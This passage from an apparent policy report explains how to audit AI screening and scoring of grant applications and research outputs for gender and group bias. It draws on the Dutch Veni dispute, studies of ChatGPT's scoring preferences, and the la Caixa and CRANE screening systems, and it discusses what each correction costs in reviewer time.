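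If the predicted score changes when only the author's track record changes, the model is using the track record. Whether it should depends on the funder's criteria. REF panels grade the output itself, so it is hard to defend giving the same article a better grade because of its author's earlier papers. A fellowship panel that has to judge the applicant may have good reason to consider those papers.

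## Finding the cause of a gap when there is no true score

If a model sees only the text, a group gap that remains after an identity-swap test must come from differences in what the groups study, which methods they use or how they write. Finding which of these causes the gap takes little more than arithmetic. It is harder to decide whether that difference justifies the gap, because the answer depends on why the groups differ and whether the experts marked that kind of work fairly.

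### A gap that comes entirely from field

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply to a funder that covers two fields. Three-quarters of the men work in field A and three-quarters of the women in field B. The experts pass 60% of everyone in A and 30% of everyone in B, while the model passes 70% and 20%.

| | Applicants (men / women) | Experts pass (men / women) | Model passes (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
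| Field A | 300 / 100 | 180 / 60 | 210 / 70 |
| Field B | 100 / 300 | 30 / 90 | 20 / 60 |
| Both fields | 400 / 400 | 210 / 150 | 230 / 130 |
| Overall pass rate | | 52.5% / 37.5% | 57.5% / 32.5% |

The gap grows from 15 points to 25, although the experts and the model each pass 360 applications, and men and women fare alike within each field. When a gap comes from a single feature, its size is

difference in how common the feature is × difference in pass rates

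That is (75% − 25%) × (60 − 30) = 15 points for the experts and 50% × (70 − 20) = 25 points for the model.

The false rejection rates differ as well. The experts passed 120 applications in field B and the model passes only 80, so it must reject at least 40 that they passed, 30 of them from women. Even if it rejects none that they passed in field A, the false rejection rate is 30 / 150 = 20% for women and 10 / 210 = 5% for men.

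How much this matters depends on how the funder divides its money. If each field has its own budget, the funder ranks applications within fields, and the model's preference for field A has no effect. If both fields share one budget, 20 more men and 20 fewer women pass, and an auditor who compared men and women only within fields would report no gap.

### The dispute over Dutch grants

The Dutch research council awards Veni grants to researchers within three years of their PhD. Romy van der Lee and Naomi Ellemers analysed 2,823 applications from 2010 to 2012 and found success rates of 17.7% for men and 14.9% for women, according to Physics Today's *Controversial Dutch study shows women continue to face gender bias in academia* (2015). The difference was barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.045).

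Albers (2015), in *Dutch research funding, gender bias, and Simpson's paradox*, argued that the pooled comparison was the wrong one. Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within the subgroups. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives a stylised version of graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women are admitted at a higher rate than men in both faculties (97% against 91%, and 33% against 20%) but at a lower rate overall (78% against 84%), because a larger share of them apply to the faculty that rejects most applicants. In the Dutch case, more women applied in fields with low success rates, such as the medical and social sciences.

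In *Reply to Albers*, van der Lee and Ellemers accepted that the overall effect of gender was not significant after they adjusted for discipline. But the gap varied between disciplines more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.025). Women did worse mainly in disciplines with many female applicants and low success rates, and Simpson's paradox can't produce a gap inside a discipline. They added that the gap widened at every step of the review, and that reviewers rated women lower than men as researchers but rated their proposals equally.

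Other critics, Volker and Steenbeek, used more years of data and compared subject areas within the social sciences. Van der Lee and Ellemers, in *Reply to Volker and Steenbeek*, answered that their data did not record those areas. They therefore can't rule out that women applied mostly in the most competitive parts of social science, in which case the paradox would recur inside the discipline. A gap that varies between nine disciplines also doesn't prove that women are disadvantaged overall. The ratings are harder to dismiss, though they can't show whether reviewers undervalued women's records or the records differed.

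An auditor can keep dividing fields into topics and subtopics until every group contains one person, but a sensible place to stop is the level at which applications compete for the same money.

In later work on the same council, Bol, de Vaan and Van de Rijt (2022) argue in *Gender-equal funding rates conceal unequal evaluations* that panel discussions and interviews can hide unequal scoring. According to *Gender differences in Dutch research funding over time* (Albers, van der Molen and Bol, 2024), the 2022 study used confidential reviews up to 2016 and found that men got better reviews but that panels then corrected for this. The council had told panels to put women first when applicants tied at the funding line. After 2015 it also introduced bias training and reworded its instructions.

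Albers and colleagues then modelled 10,076 Veni applications from 2012 to 2021, allowing for field. In the social sciences and humanities, the predicted success rates were 14.8% for men and 10.3% for women in 2012, and 9.7% for men and 14.1% for women in 2021. They found no gender difference in the two schemes for more senior researchers. They suggest that panels may now be overcorrecting, but they couldn't test this because they had only the numbers of applications and awards.

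A predictor trained on those early reviewers' scores would probably favour men, while one trained on recent awards would probably favour women. Each could closely match the judgements of the experts it was trained on. An auditor therefore has to say which experts' judgements, from which years, are the benchmark.

### When adjustment hides discrimination

*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines a difference as any observed gap, a bias as a direct causal effect that people consider unjustified, and a disparity as a causal effect, direct or indirect, with a bias somewhere along its path. If women publish less because of unfair treatment, and a university promotes people who publish more, the promotion decision may contain no bias, but the resulting gender gap in promotions is still a disparity. Whether an effect is justified is an ethical question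 that data can't settle.

Suppose men and women write equally good papers, but journals hold women to a higher standard, so 60% of men's papers and 40% of women's appear in leading journals. A model passes 70% of papers from leading journals and 20% of the others, so 50% of men's papers pass and 40% of women's. The gap disappears if the auditor adjusts for journal, although the journals' discrimination caused all of it. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-field example, and the auditor can't tell from the scores that the reason for the uneven split is different.

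Career stage raises the same difficulty. The Bennett School (2026) reports that at the University of Cambridge, award rates rise with seniority and women are under-represented among senior academics. Adjusting for seniority would remove the part of a gender gap that comes from this under-representation, whatever its cause.

Adjustment can also make biased scoring look fair. Suppose a university hires women only if they are better than the men it hires. The women's applications deserve an average of 4.4 and the men's 4.2, but reviewers mark women down by 0.2. Both groups then average 4.2, and an auditor who compares applicants within that university finds no gap. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) raises this possibility in its 2026 study of over 70,000 applications to 43 programmes at eight funders, including UKRI. The study found no clear gender difference in success rates. Traag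 writes in *We found no gender differences in research funding rates* that this result neither rules out bias nor shows it, because nobody can observe applicants' quality directly.

Selection can create a false gap too. Traag and Waltman discuss a paper, since retracted, which reported that junior researchers with female mentors were cited less. The paper recommended pairing women with male mentors, but it counted only people who had stayed in academia. If women with male mentors are more likely to leave unless they are exceptionally able, those who stay will be cited more, even if a mentor's sex has no effect on citations. An auditor runs the same risk by testing a model only on applications that passed an early rejection stage.

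Adjusting for field can also remove something that matters, even though Albers's critique of the Dutch figures makes it look compulsory. *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* (James, Buelow and colleagues, 2024) used New Zealand's national assessment, in which panels score each academic's research out of 700. The table gives the scores the paper's model predicts for a 50-year-old academic at one university in 2018.

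| Share of men in the discipline | Man's expected score | Woman's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, such as physics or philosophy | 452 | 433 |
| 50%, such as psychology or law | 432 | 396 |
| 25%, such as nursing or education | 411 | 359 |

An auditor who adjusts for discipline compares men with women within each row and ignores the drop between rows, which is 41 points for men and 74 for women. Differences in the number of publications don't fully explain this pattern. James and colleagues studied 384 academics at one university and found that the share of men in a discipline still predicted scores after allowing for each person's number of outputs. In Australian grants in 2019, the predicted success rates for both sexes were about 17% to 18% in a discipline with 25% men and 22% to 23% in one with 75%.

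James and colleagues suspect that evaluators value what they see as women's research less, but their data show only a correlation, and disciplines differ in many ways besides their sex balance. The study of US health awards traced much of the low success of some topics to the institutes that handled them, which is a reason not to blame reviewers too quickly.

Some researchers would adjust for more factors. Van den Besselaar et al. (2024), in *Gender bias in grant allocation*, define direct gender bias as the effect of gender that remains after controlling for merit and other relevant criteria. Van den Besselaar and Mom (2022), in *Gender differences in research grant allocation*, object that most studies compare success rates without any measure of merit. The objection is sound, because equal success rates are a fair target only if the groups' applications are equally good. But the estimate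 of the remaining gender effect is only as reliable as the measure of merit, and Traag warns that peer review and citations may carry the same bias the auditor is looking for.

An auditor can start without choosing one of these positions. They can report the unadjusted gap, then show how much of it disappears after adjusting for each factor and state whether the funder's own criteria justify rewarding that factor.

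| Factor | How to trace a gap to it | When adjusting for it hides discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Compare the overall gap with the gap inside each field | Experts undervalue a field because of who works in it |
| Topic | Group abstracts by their wording and compare rank gains between groups | Reviewers treat one community's problems as minor |
| Method | Label a sample as survey, interview, trial or theory | The criteria accept any rigorous method, but the scores favour one |
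| Writing style | Rewrite abstracts without changing their content and score them again | Style reflects first language or access to editing |
| Career stage | Compare people at the same stage | Earlier unfairness slowed one group's promotion |
| Journal | Compare papers in the same journal | Editors held one group to a higher standard |

To measure each factor's contribution, the auditor can regress rank gain on group, then add the factors and see how much the group's coefficient shrinks. When factors overlap, the estimates depend on the order in which they are added. Suppose women lose 4 percentile points under the model. Adding field first cuts the loss to 1 point, and adding method afterwards changes nothing. Adding method first cuts the loss to 2 points, and adding field then cuts it to 1. Field therefore accounts for 1 to 3 points and method for 0 to 2, and the auditor should report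 those ranges instead of choosing the order that gives the simpler explanation.

### What language models reward

A factor can explain why a model widens a gap only if the groups differ on it, the factor raises the model's scores more or less than the experts' scores, and these two differences combine to widen the gap. Published studies mostly measure how models respond to such factors, and few have expert scores for the same articles.

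Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. Within each field, they drew equal numbers of articles from each journal in every year, so that changes in the mix of journals would not affect the scores. They ran a separate regression for each field.

Newer articles scored higher in all 26 fields, even after adjustment for abstract length and the first author's country. The average correlation between score and year was 0.18 over 20 years, or about 0.03 standard deviations per year. If one group's outputs were on average a year newer than another's, perhaps because the group was younger, the resulting advantage would be too small for most audits to detect.

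Articles with longer abstracts tended to have higher scores, significantly so in 23 fields. Thelwall and Kurt think the main reason may be that better journals allow longer abstracts. In medicine, veterinary science and agriculture, journals from countries where English isn't the main language were over-represented among the lowest scorers, and some of their abstracts were translations. Average scores also differed widely between fields, with biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics at the top and veterinary science at the bottom. A funder that used one cut-off for all fields would therefore favour those with higher average scores.

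Articles with Canadian first authors scored higher in every field. Most of the large publishing countries did better than the rest of the world, with India the main exception. British authors did not stand out, although ChatGPT was applying British criteria. These results don't fit a simple preference for English speakers. On average, all the factors together explained only 12% of the variation in scores within a field. Without expert scores, nobody can tell whether the country effects come from the quality of the research, the writing or the model.

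Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, looked for preferences without deciding in advance what they would be. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals five times each. Thelwall split the articles at the median score and tested whether each word in the titles and abstracts was more common in one half, correcting for the number of tests.

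Articles that GPT-OSS scored highly more often mentioned viruses, genes, cells and mice, while those it scored low more often mentioned questionnaires, hospitals, patients and students. From the word counts, about three-quarters of articles that mentioned "virus" were in the upper half of scores, compared with about a quarter of those that mentioned "questionnaire". Similar patterns appeared within individual journals, so differences in journal quality can't explain all of them. "Interviews" and "qualitative" each went with higher scores in one journal, so the patterns didn't always disadvantage qualitative work.

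The strongest signal was stylistic. The word "we" appeared in 55.5% of high-scoring articles and 39.1% of low-scoring ones. Section headings from structured abstracts, such as "objectives" and "methods", were associated with low scores. Authors often have no choice about those headings because the journal requires them.

Even a strong preference produces only a modest gap between groups that differ little. If 10% of women's articles and 5% of men's used questionnaires, GPT-OSS's preference would lower the share of women's articles in the upper half by about 5% × 26 = 1.3 percentage points relative to men's. Men and women differ much more in some areas. Kousha and Thelwall report that women publish 19 times as many UK articles as men in maternity and midwifery, and men publish 12.5 times as many as women in geometry and topology. They also report that women are more likely to use qualitative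 methods or interviews in some fields.

A model's preference widens its gap with the experts only to the extent that they don't share it. REF 2021 panels also tended to give lower scores to education and qualitative research, so a model that marks such work down may only be copying them. In clinical medicine, Thelwall reports earlier evidence that ChatGPT did depart from the experts. It ranked genetics and other basic biology higher, relative to studies of patients, than departments' REF averages did, though those averages are weak evidence.

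Comparing two models partly makes up for the missing expert scores. GPT-OSS gave relatively higher scores than Gemma to virus research and articles that mentioned China, while Gemma gave relatively higher scores to machine learning and randomised trials. Since both models scored the same articles against the same criteria, at least one must be biased on those topics, though the comparison can't show which. Using the full text instead of the abstract also changed the relative scores of topics for both models, so an audit of abstract scores doesn't cover a system that uses the full text.

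Differences in abstract complexity do not explain men's gains under ChatGPT in the gender study of REF articles. An earlier study by Kousha and Thelwall found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to more complex abstracts. Judged by sentence length and syllables per word, women's abstracts were more complex than men's in 20 of the 34 Units, including most of those in the social sciences and humanities, which should have helped women. However, a readability formula misses much of what people mean by style, including the use of "we".

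### When the experts may be wrong

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each deserve to pass. The experts pass all 50 deserving men plus 5 other men, but only 45 of the deserving women. A perfect model would pass the 100 deserving applicants. Audited against the experts' decisions, it would have a false rejection rate of 5 / 55 = 9% for men and 0% for women, so it would look biased against men.

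Traag and Waltman make this argument in general terms. If the experts' decisions contain a disparity, a model with equal error rates for both groups reproduces it, and correcting the disparity requires unequal error rates. They also reject calibration as a test of fairness, because a model can predict unfair outcomes accurately for everyone.

The same audit figures could also come from a bad model. If 55 men and 45 women deserved to pass, a model that passed 50 of each would be making mistakes, perhaps because noise had shrunk the gap. A funder can't tell from the pass rates which case it has, so a supplier who says that a model "corrects human bias" needs evidence from outside the two sets of scores.

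One response is that expert judgement is the only usable standard, so it makes no sense to ask whether a model improves on it. There are good reasons for this view. Originality, significance and rigour are matters of judgement, and the funder's criteria require experts to judge them. Researchers trust citations and language models as indicators of quality partly because they correlate with expert scores, so using them to overrule the experts looks circular. Experts can also explain their decisions and answer for them.

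But experts can be wrong by their own criteria. Reviewers who saw a Nobel laureate's name on a paper recommended rejecting it far less often than those who saw a newcomer's name on the same text. Even without a true score for the paper, we can tell that some of the reviewers were influenced by something the criteria exclude. The Dutch figures raise a different problem for this view, because the gap in expert decisions reversed within a decade and the standard would have reversed with it.

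Experts' actual scores are better treated as an imperfect sample of expert judgement. Thelwall suggests that the correct score might be the average or most common score from a large group of experts. Averaging removes the noise from individual reviewers but leaves any prejudice that most of them share. To test for shared prejudice, an auditor has to change the conditions in which experts judge.

### Checks from outside the scores

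Blind re-review is the most direct way to find the cause of a gap. The auditor draws a random sample of men's and women's applications, removes names and other identifying details, and asks new reviewers to score them. If the gap between men's and women's scores is smaller than it was originally, knowing who applied probably affected the original scores, provided the two groups of reviewers were otherwise alike. The auditor can then check whether the model's predictions differ from the original scores in the same direction as the blind scores do.

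Drawing applications at random matters because low scores tend to rise on re-review. With three reviewers each time and the level of agreement found at UKRI, an application that first scored one standard deviation below average would, on average, score only about half a standard deviation below on re-review. An auditor who re-reviewed only the women's applications that the experts scored low and the model scored high would therefore find "undervalued" applications whether or not anyone was biased.

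The main obstacle to blind re-review is the number of new reviews it needs. With three original and three new reviewers per application, 300 men and 300 women would be enough to detect a change in the gap of about 0.23 standard deviations. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 1,600 of each and nearly 10,000 new reviews, from people who already turn down most requests. Blind reviewers can also still see the topic, method and style, so if most experts undervalue nursing research, removing the names won't reveal it.

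If two panels scored the same articles, as happened with duplicates in REF 2021, an auditor could measure how much the gap between groups differs between panels. If a model's gap differs from the first panel's by no more than the second panel's does, the difference is within the range of ordinary expert disagreement. Articles submitted to different Units could also show whether, for example, public health panels score the same interview study higher than clinical panels do. However, comparing panels cannot reveal a bias that both share, and the REF 2021 scores no longer exist.

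Later outcomes seem not to depend on reviewers, so they could help show whether a funder holds women to a higher standard. If it does, women close to the funding line should do better afterwards than men close to it. Comparing the averages of all funded women and men can give the wrong answer. Suppose the line is 60 for men and 70 for women, half of the funded men are at 65 and half at 95, and every funded woman is at 72. The men average 80, so the women do worse on average despite clearing a higher line. Comparing only people close to the line avoids this problem but leaves few cases.

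Outcomes have other problems. A funder usually knows much less about what became of the projects it rejected than about those it funded. Funding also helps to produce results, so a funded project's success is partly an effect of the decision that the auditor wants to check. Outcomes can also take years to appear, by which time the funder may have replaced the model.

Citations arrive sooner and exist for almost every published paper, whatever score the panel gave it, but they have group gaps of their own. Traag and Waltman describe studies that trace the gap between men's and women's citations to career length, productivity, journal prestige and collaboration, all of which can reflect earlier inequality. Men also cite themselves more, mostly because they have published more. Adjusting citations for field and year removes some of the differences between kinds of research, but does not correct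 for any of these factors.

Citations also agree only modestly with language models' scores. Thelwall and Kurt found average correlations of 0.23 to 0.25 between citations and ChatGPT's scores for articles old enough to have been cited. If a model and citations both move one group up, that gives the model some support, but both may reflect the same fashionable topics. The agreement is even weaker evidence for a trained predictor like the 2022 REF model, because citations were among its features.

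## Deciding what to do with the result

If a funder finds that its model wrongly rejects applications from women more often than those from men, it can drop the model, change it, or have people read the applications it rejects. Most of these choices take up reviewers' time, and some only move the errors from one group to another.

### What each choice costs

In the earlier example with 600 men and 400 women, the model wrongly rejected 60 of the 300 men and 72 of the 180 women whom the experts had passed. Suppose the funder uses this model to reject the 520 lowest-ranked applications and sends only the rest to reviewers. A full assessment takes three reviewers two hours each, and a quick check of a rejection takes two people half an hour each.

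| Choice | Men's false rejection rate | Women's false rejection rate | Gap (points) | Reading time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 0% | 0 | 6,000 |
| Model rejects 520 unread | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2,880 |
| Model rejects only the lowest 200 unread | 2% | 9% | 7 | 4,800 |
| Separate cut-offs for men and women | 27% | 27% | 0 | 2,880 |
| Two people check every rejection | 10% | 20% | 10 | 4,380 |
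| Reviewers fully assess 100 random rejections | 16% | 32% | 16 | 3,480 |
| Model only checks the reviewers | 0% | 0% | 0 | 6,790 |

The table assumes that fresh reviewers would make the same decisions as the experts. If they agreed as weakly as UKRI's reviewers do, they would often decide differently, so re-reading would recover fewer of these applications than the table shows. The rows for the lowest 200 and for separate cut-offs also assume that the scores follow bell curves.

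Dropping the model removes its errors but leaves the experts' own gap, which is 5 points here, and the workload that made the funder want a model. The funder may then turn to a method that is harder to audit, such as limiting applications. UKRI plans to do this for popular calls, often by capping the number each university can submit. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, reports that a UKRI-commissioned review warned that universities' internal selection could add bias. The funder would have no scores for the people whose universities turned them away.

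A cheaper compromise is to let the model reject fewer applications. If it rejects only the lowest 200, it wrongly rejects about 6 men and 17 women. The gap between men's and women's wrongful rejection rates falls from 20 percentage points to 7, but women are now nearly five times as likely as men to be wrongly rejected, up from twice as likely. An audit report should give the rates for both men and women, because the gap alone overstates the improvement.

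### Changing the model or its scores

If an identity-swap test shows that a prompted language model responds to names or universities, the funder should remove them from the input. Doing so takes no extra reading time, and the funder rarely has a reason to supply them. Removing them can't eliminate an indirect gap, though. La Caixa's model, for example, receives no personal data, but its developers still worry that it could learn biases from past reviews.

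Journals and track records are harder to remove because a trained predictor relies on them for much of its accuracy. Suppose removing the track record changes the false rejection rates from 20% for men and 40% for women to 32% and 42%. The gap has halved, but only because the rate for men rose more than the rate for women. The funder must repeat the whole audit after removing an input, and should reject a change that makes every group worse off.

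Correcting the scores works well when the gap comes from differences between fields. In the earlier two-field example, the model favoured field A more strongly than the experts did. If the funder ranks applications within each field and passes the same share of each field as the experts did, the model's gap between men and women falls from 25 points to the experts' 15, without using anyone's sex in the calculation. The correction doesn't affect a gap within a field, and it keeps the experts' division between fields, whether or not that division was fair.

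Separate cut-offs for men and women could close the gap. Passing about 285 men and 195 women would give both groups a false rejection rate of about 27%. About 132 people would still be wrongly rejected, but the number of women would fall from 72 to about 50, and the number of men would rise from 60 to about 82.

This is also legally the riskiest choice. Rejecting a man with a score that would have been enough for a woman is direct discrimination because of sex, which a funder generally can't justify by pointing to a good aim. Adding points to every woman's score has the same effect and raises the same legal problem. The Equality Act lets organisations treat disabled people more favourably than others, but a funder would rarely have enough disabled applicants to work out the right cut-off. The data-protection condition that allows equality monitoring also doesn't allow decisions about particular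 people.

### Having people read the rejections

Checking every rejection reduces errors only if the checkers overrule the model when it is wrong. The table is based on the assumption that they send half of the rejected applications the experts would have passed, and a quarter of the others, for full review. That comes to 163 applications, and the funder still saves about 1,600 hours.

The check can also leave the gap as it was. If the checkers rescue half of the wrongly rejected men but only a quarter of the wrongly rejected women, the false rejection rates fall to 10% and 30%, but the gap is still 20 points. The funder should therefore record who the checkers rescue in each group, as well as who the model rejects.

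Reviewing a random sample of rejections corrects fewer wrong rejections, but it takes the least work to keep measuring errors. Suppose reviewers fully assess 50 rejected men and 50 rejected women, without knowing that the model rejected them, and would pass 11 of the men and 14 of the women. The model rejected 270 men, so about 59 of them would have passed review. Reviewers passed 240 of the men the model let through, so the men's false rejection rate is about 59 / (240 + 59) = 20%. The same calculation gives 39% for women.

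A sample this small gives wide margins of error, roughly 11% to 27% for men and 26% to 48% for women. To narrow them, the funder would need to combine several calls or read more rejected applications. It should also let the applications that pass compete for funding, because otherwise it would knowingly reject good work.

The remaining choice is to have reviewers assess everything and use the model to choose which decisions get a second look. Thelwall and colleagues suggest this as a way to check for bias. The model can't wrongly reject anyone, but reading time goes up, and the second look doesn't benefit men and women equally. In the example, the model would have passed 90 men and 42 women whom the experts rejected. Re-reading those applications would give a second chance to 15% of all men but only 10.5% of all women.

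### La Caixa's checked rejections

The la Caixa Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses a model to screen applications to its biomedical research programme. The programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in fifteen. The fullest account of this screening is *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024).

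The foundation trained three language models on the full text of past proposals and their review scores, which run from 1 to 8. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class covered expected scores below 5.54. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two experts who have served on earlier selection committees then read it, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to full review.

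In 2022 the foundation ran the system in secret alongside its normal process, so every proposal still got a full review. It used the system for real in 2023.

| | 2022 trial | 2023 live use |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 |
| Rescued by the checkers | 30 | 35 |
| Confirmed for removal | 86 | 63 |
| Rescued proposals that reached interview | 0 | 1 |
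| Removed proposals that would have won funding | 1 | Unknown |

In the trial, the checkers reinstated 30 proposals that did not win funding and confirmed the removal of one that did. If about 30 proposals won that year, the false rejection rate was about 3%, but with so few winners it could plausibly have been as high as 17%. The checkers also read 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and chose to discard one that later won funding. Both winners were unlike the projects the programme usually funds.

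The checkers said that knowing the model had flagged a proposal could prejudice them. The foundation responded by stressing that sending a weak proposal to review is a much less serious mistake than discarding a good one. It decided against hiding the flags, because checkers who didn't know about them would have to do a full review.

Under the foundation's current rules, each proposal gets at least three reviews, so at that rate removing 63 proposals in 2023 would have saved 189 reviews. But two people checked each flagged proposal, for a total of 196 checks. The foundation saves time only if a check is much quicker than a review, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are superficial.

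Some evaluators doubted that the saving was worth the trouble and suggested a lottery among proposals that pass the initial screening. A lottery would treat groups alike on average. The foundation objected that about 30% of the proposals reaching reviewers are still too weak to fund.

Before the trial, the foundation examined its past human scores for bias, including by gender and geography, and found no evidence that reviewers had introduced any. It did not publish the equivalent test of the model. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues ask whether the system flags a disproportionate number of proposals led by women, but their paper gives no figures by group. The foundation could easily check. If women led 40% of the proposals in 2022, an audit could reliably detect a gap of about 9 percentage points in removal rates, such as 12% for men and 21% for women. The foundation could also count how many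 of the 86 removed proposals had review scores above the bottom class, which would be a much better basis for estimating false rejection rates than a single lost winner.

The ”la Caixa” Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for its 2025 call give applicants a fairly clear explanation. They describe a model, trained on earlier calls, that analyses text without personal data and flags proposals with a very low chance of success. The foundation promises that two experts will check each flagged proposal. Applicants can't appeal, though they can apply again in later years. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had called the lack of an appeal their main concern, because the checkers have an incentive to agree with the model.

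### CRANE's unread rejections

CRANE, an EPSRC-funded cybersecurity research network, opened a call in June 2026 for pilot projects worth up to £50,000 each, with about £580,000 to award in total. CRANE (2026) told applicants in the call document that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

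An applicant could reasonably have read this as a promise that a person would assess every proposal. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in late September that AI had removed half of the proposals before anyone read them. No reviewer was accountable for those rejections. After criticism from academics, CRANE agreed on 5 October to look again at every application, the magazine reported. CRANE had planned for projects to start between October and December.

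The call document mentions neither a test for group differences nor an earlier trial of the AI. CRANE was in the first phase of a five-year programme, so it probably had few past decisions to test a model on, whereas la Caixa had several years of scores. CRANE may also have lacked the data for an equality audit, because the documents applicants had to submit covered the project, its costs and the team's track record, but not protected characteristics.

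CRANE had tried to help early-career researchers by relaxing the usual eligibility rules for them and allowing the panel to favour them when applications tied. But the tie-break could not have helped an early-career researcher whom the AI had rejected, because their application would never have reached the panel.

The reassessment could produce the evidence that CRANE lacked. If reviewers score all the proposals without knowing which ones the AI rejected, CRANE can count how many of the rejected ones it would have funded. The budget covers only about a dozen awards of the maximum size, or more if they are smaller, so the result might show that the AI rejected several winners but is unlikely to show a gap between groups.

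La Caixa did better than CRANE in testing its AI on a call where it could do no harm, keeping people in the decision and telling applicants how the system worked. The criticism of CRANE doesn't show that its AI was less accurate than la Caixa's, since nobody has published figures that would allow a comparison.

### Academics' doubts about human verification

The REF-AI report, a study of how the REF might use generative AI, recommended a human verification step to confirm that final judgements rest on academic expertise. It found notable scepticism among academics, particularly in the arts, humanities and social sciences, while larger, well-resourced universities were more open to AI.

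Gadd and Parsons, in *Before we automate REF there are three issues we need to talk*, argue that verification could weaken the expertise it depends on. If panel members mostly oversee a model's judgements, they get less practice in close reading, and by the 2030s or 2040s too few people may be able to spot its mistakes. This is a prediction, since nobody has yet run REF panels this way. In a comment on the article, the computer scientist Nicholas Caldwell raises the more immediate problem that panel members who see a model's grade will probably follow it. A REF panel could test for this by showing the grade to half of its members and comparing their marks with those of the others.

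Gadd and Parsons also question whose views the study collected. Half of its interviewees worked at Russell Group universities, which are large, research-intensive and make up about 15% of the institutions submitting to the REF. The imbalance is smaller than it sounds, because these universities employ far more than 15% of the academics involved. It could still matter if staff elsewhere could be harmed more by a model that rewards prestige.

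### Why one audit is not enough

An audit's results apply only to the model version, task and set of applications it tested. UKRI projects are testing AI to reject applications early, to act as a reviewer, and to act as a meta-reviewer, which weighs up other reviews (RoRI's *AI in Funding* describes a talk about these projects). A model that adds no gap between groups as one of four reviewers could add a large one when it decides which applications reviewers see.

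Even if the model and its use stay the same, the applications change. A trained predictor learns what scored well in the past, and la Caixa warns its checkers that the models may flag good proposals because they differ from earlier ones. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of good applications on familiar topics and 40% of those on new topics. If 10% of each group's good applications are on new topics, the false rejection rate is 13% for both men and women. If the share rises to 30% for women the following year, their rate becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19% while the men's stays at 13%, so a 6-point gap opens without any change to the model.

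The experts' standards can change too. UKRI is trialling a way of weighing excellence against the strategic aims of each call, so scores from its 2023 calls may be a poor guide to what its panels will reward in 2027. La Caixa did not extend its system to its innovation programme, because it had too little data, and because the proposals and criteria varied too much.

Applicants also adapt to the model. La Caixa has developed charts showing which sections of a proposal lower its predicted score and hopes eventually to give applicants this kind of feedback. That would make rejections easier to understand, but it would also teach people to write for the model. Applicants with large research offices would probably learn fastest, which could widen a gap between universities.

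Retraining a model on its own decisions causes a less visible problem. La Caixa retrains its models every year and labels the proposals they discarded as weak, although those proposals have no review scores. Suppose 100 proposals use interviews, and reviewers would put 30 of them in the bottom class. The model rejects 40, of which only 20 belong there. Reviewers read the other 60 and put 10 in the bottom class. The next year's training data will contain 50 interview proposals labelled weak instead of 30, and the model will learn to mark down interviews more heavily. An auditor who relied on the same records would find no false rejections, because the funder recorded every rejection as correct.

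Two experts confirm each of la Caixa's removals, which limits the damage, but they missed a winning proposal in the trial. A random sample fixes the problem more reliably. If reviewers fully assess 10 of the 40 rejected proposals and put 5 in the bottom class, the funder can count each of the 10 as four proposals in the training data. That gives 20 weak proposals among the 40, which is the right number. The sample also provides human decisions to compare with the model's in the next audit. Without a sample, UKRI's planned trial on past applications might be the last time it has a human decision on everything the model would reject.

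A sensible schedule is to audit every call for the first few years, and again before any change to the model, its instructions, the criteria or the application form. Frequent changes make small groups harder to audit, because results from different versions can't simply be combined. With a prompted language model, the funder can avoid this problem by having each new version score the same set of old applications. The same method works for a trained predictor only if the old applications weren't in its training data.

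### What the audit report should contain

- The decision the scores inform, the model version, its instructions and every input it receives.
- The applications covered, the source of the experts' scores and the number of people in each group, including those who withheld their details.
- The smallest gap the funder decided would matter, when it decided this, and the smallest gap the audit could detect.
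- The experts' gap, the model's gap and the change between them, with margins of error, overall and within each call or field.
- False rejection rates for each group, with the number of people behind each percentage.
- The results of identity-swap tests, and how much of any remaining gap comes from field, topic, method or career stage.
- How many of the model's rejections people checked, and how many they reversed, by group.
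- What the funder told applicants, and how they can challenge a decision.
- What the funder changed as a result, what that costs in reading time, and the results of testing the model again after the change.
- Who carried out the audit, who paid for it, and what will trigger the next one.

If a group is too small to test, the report should say so, because readers could otherwise assume that the auditor had tested it and found no bias.

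### Who should carry out the audit

The auditor should be independent of the people who built the model and of those who want to use it. La Caixa's staff and its suppliers wrote the 2024 paper. They were candid about the winner their system removed, but an outside auditor would probably have insisted on figures by group.

Independent specialists are scarce. The Research on Research Institute worked with 13 funders on *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook about using AI responsibly. Thelwall, one of its authors, also led most of the UK studies of these models' accuracy, and the la Caixa Foundation helps to fund the institute. These links are no reason to distrust the handbook, but a funder may do better to hire statisticians who have no history with these systems.

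The EPSRC's analysis of its own awards is a useful precedent because the council opened its records to an independent body and an outside committee steered the work. In an audit of a model, outside statisticians would write the plan before seeing any scores, run the tests on coded records and have the right to publish the results. Researchers from the affected groups should help choose the comparisons and decide how small a gap matters. Gadd and Parsons make a similar point about the REF-AI report, whose four authors were all men, three of them senior and white.

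A network with £580,000 to award can't reasonably pay for all this. If networks like CRANE are going to use AI to reject applications, the research council that funds them should arrange the audit and combine the data from several networks. Until then, the networks could have people read every application.
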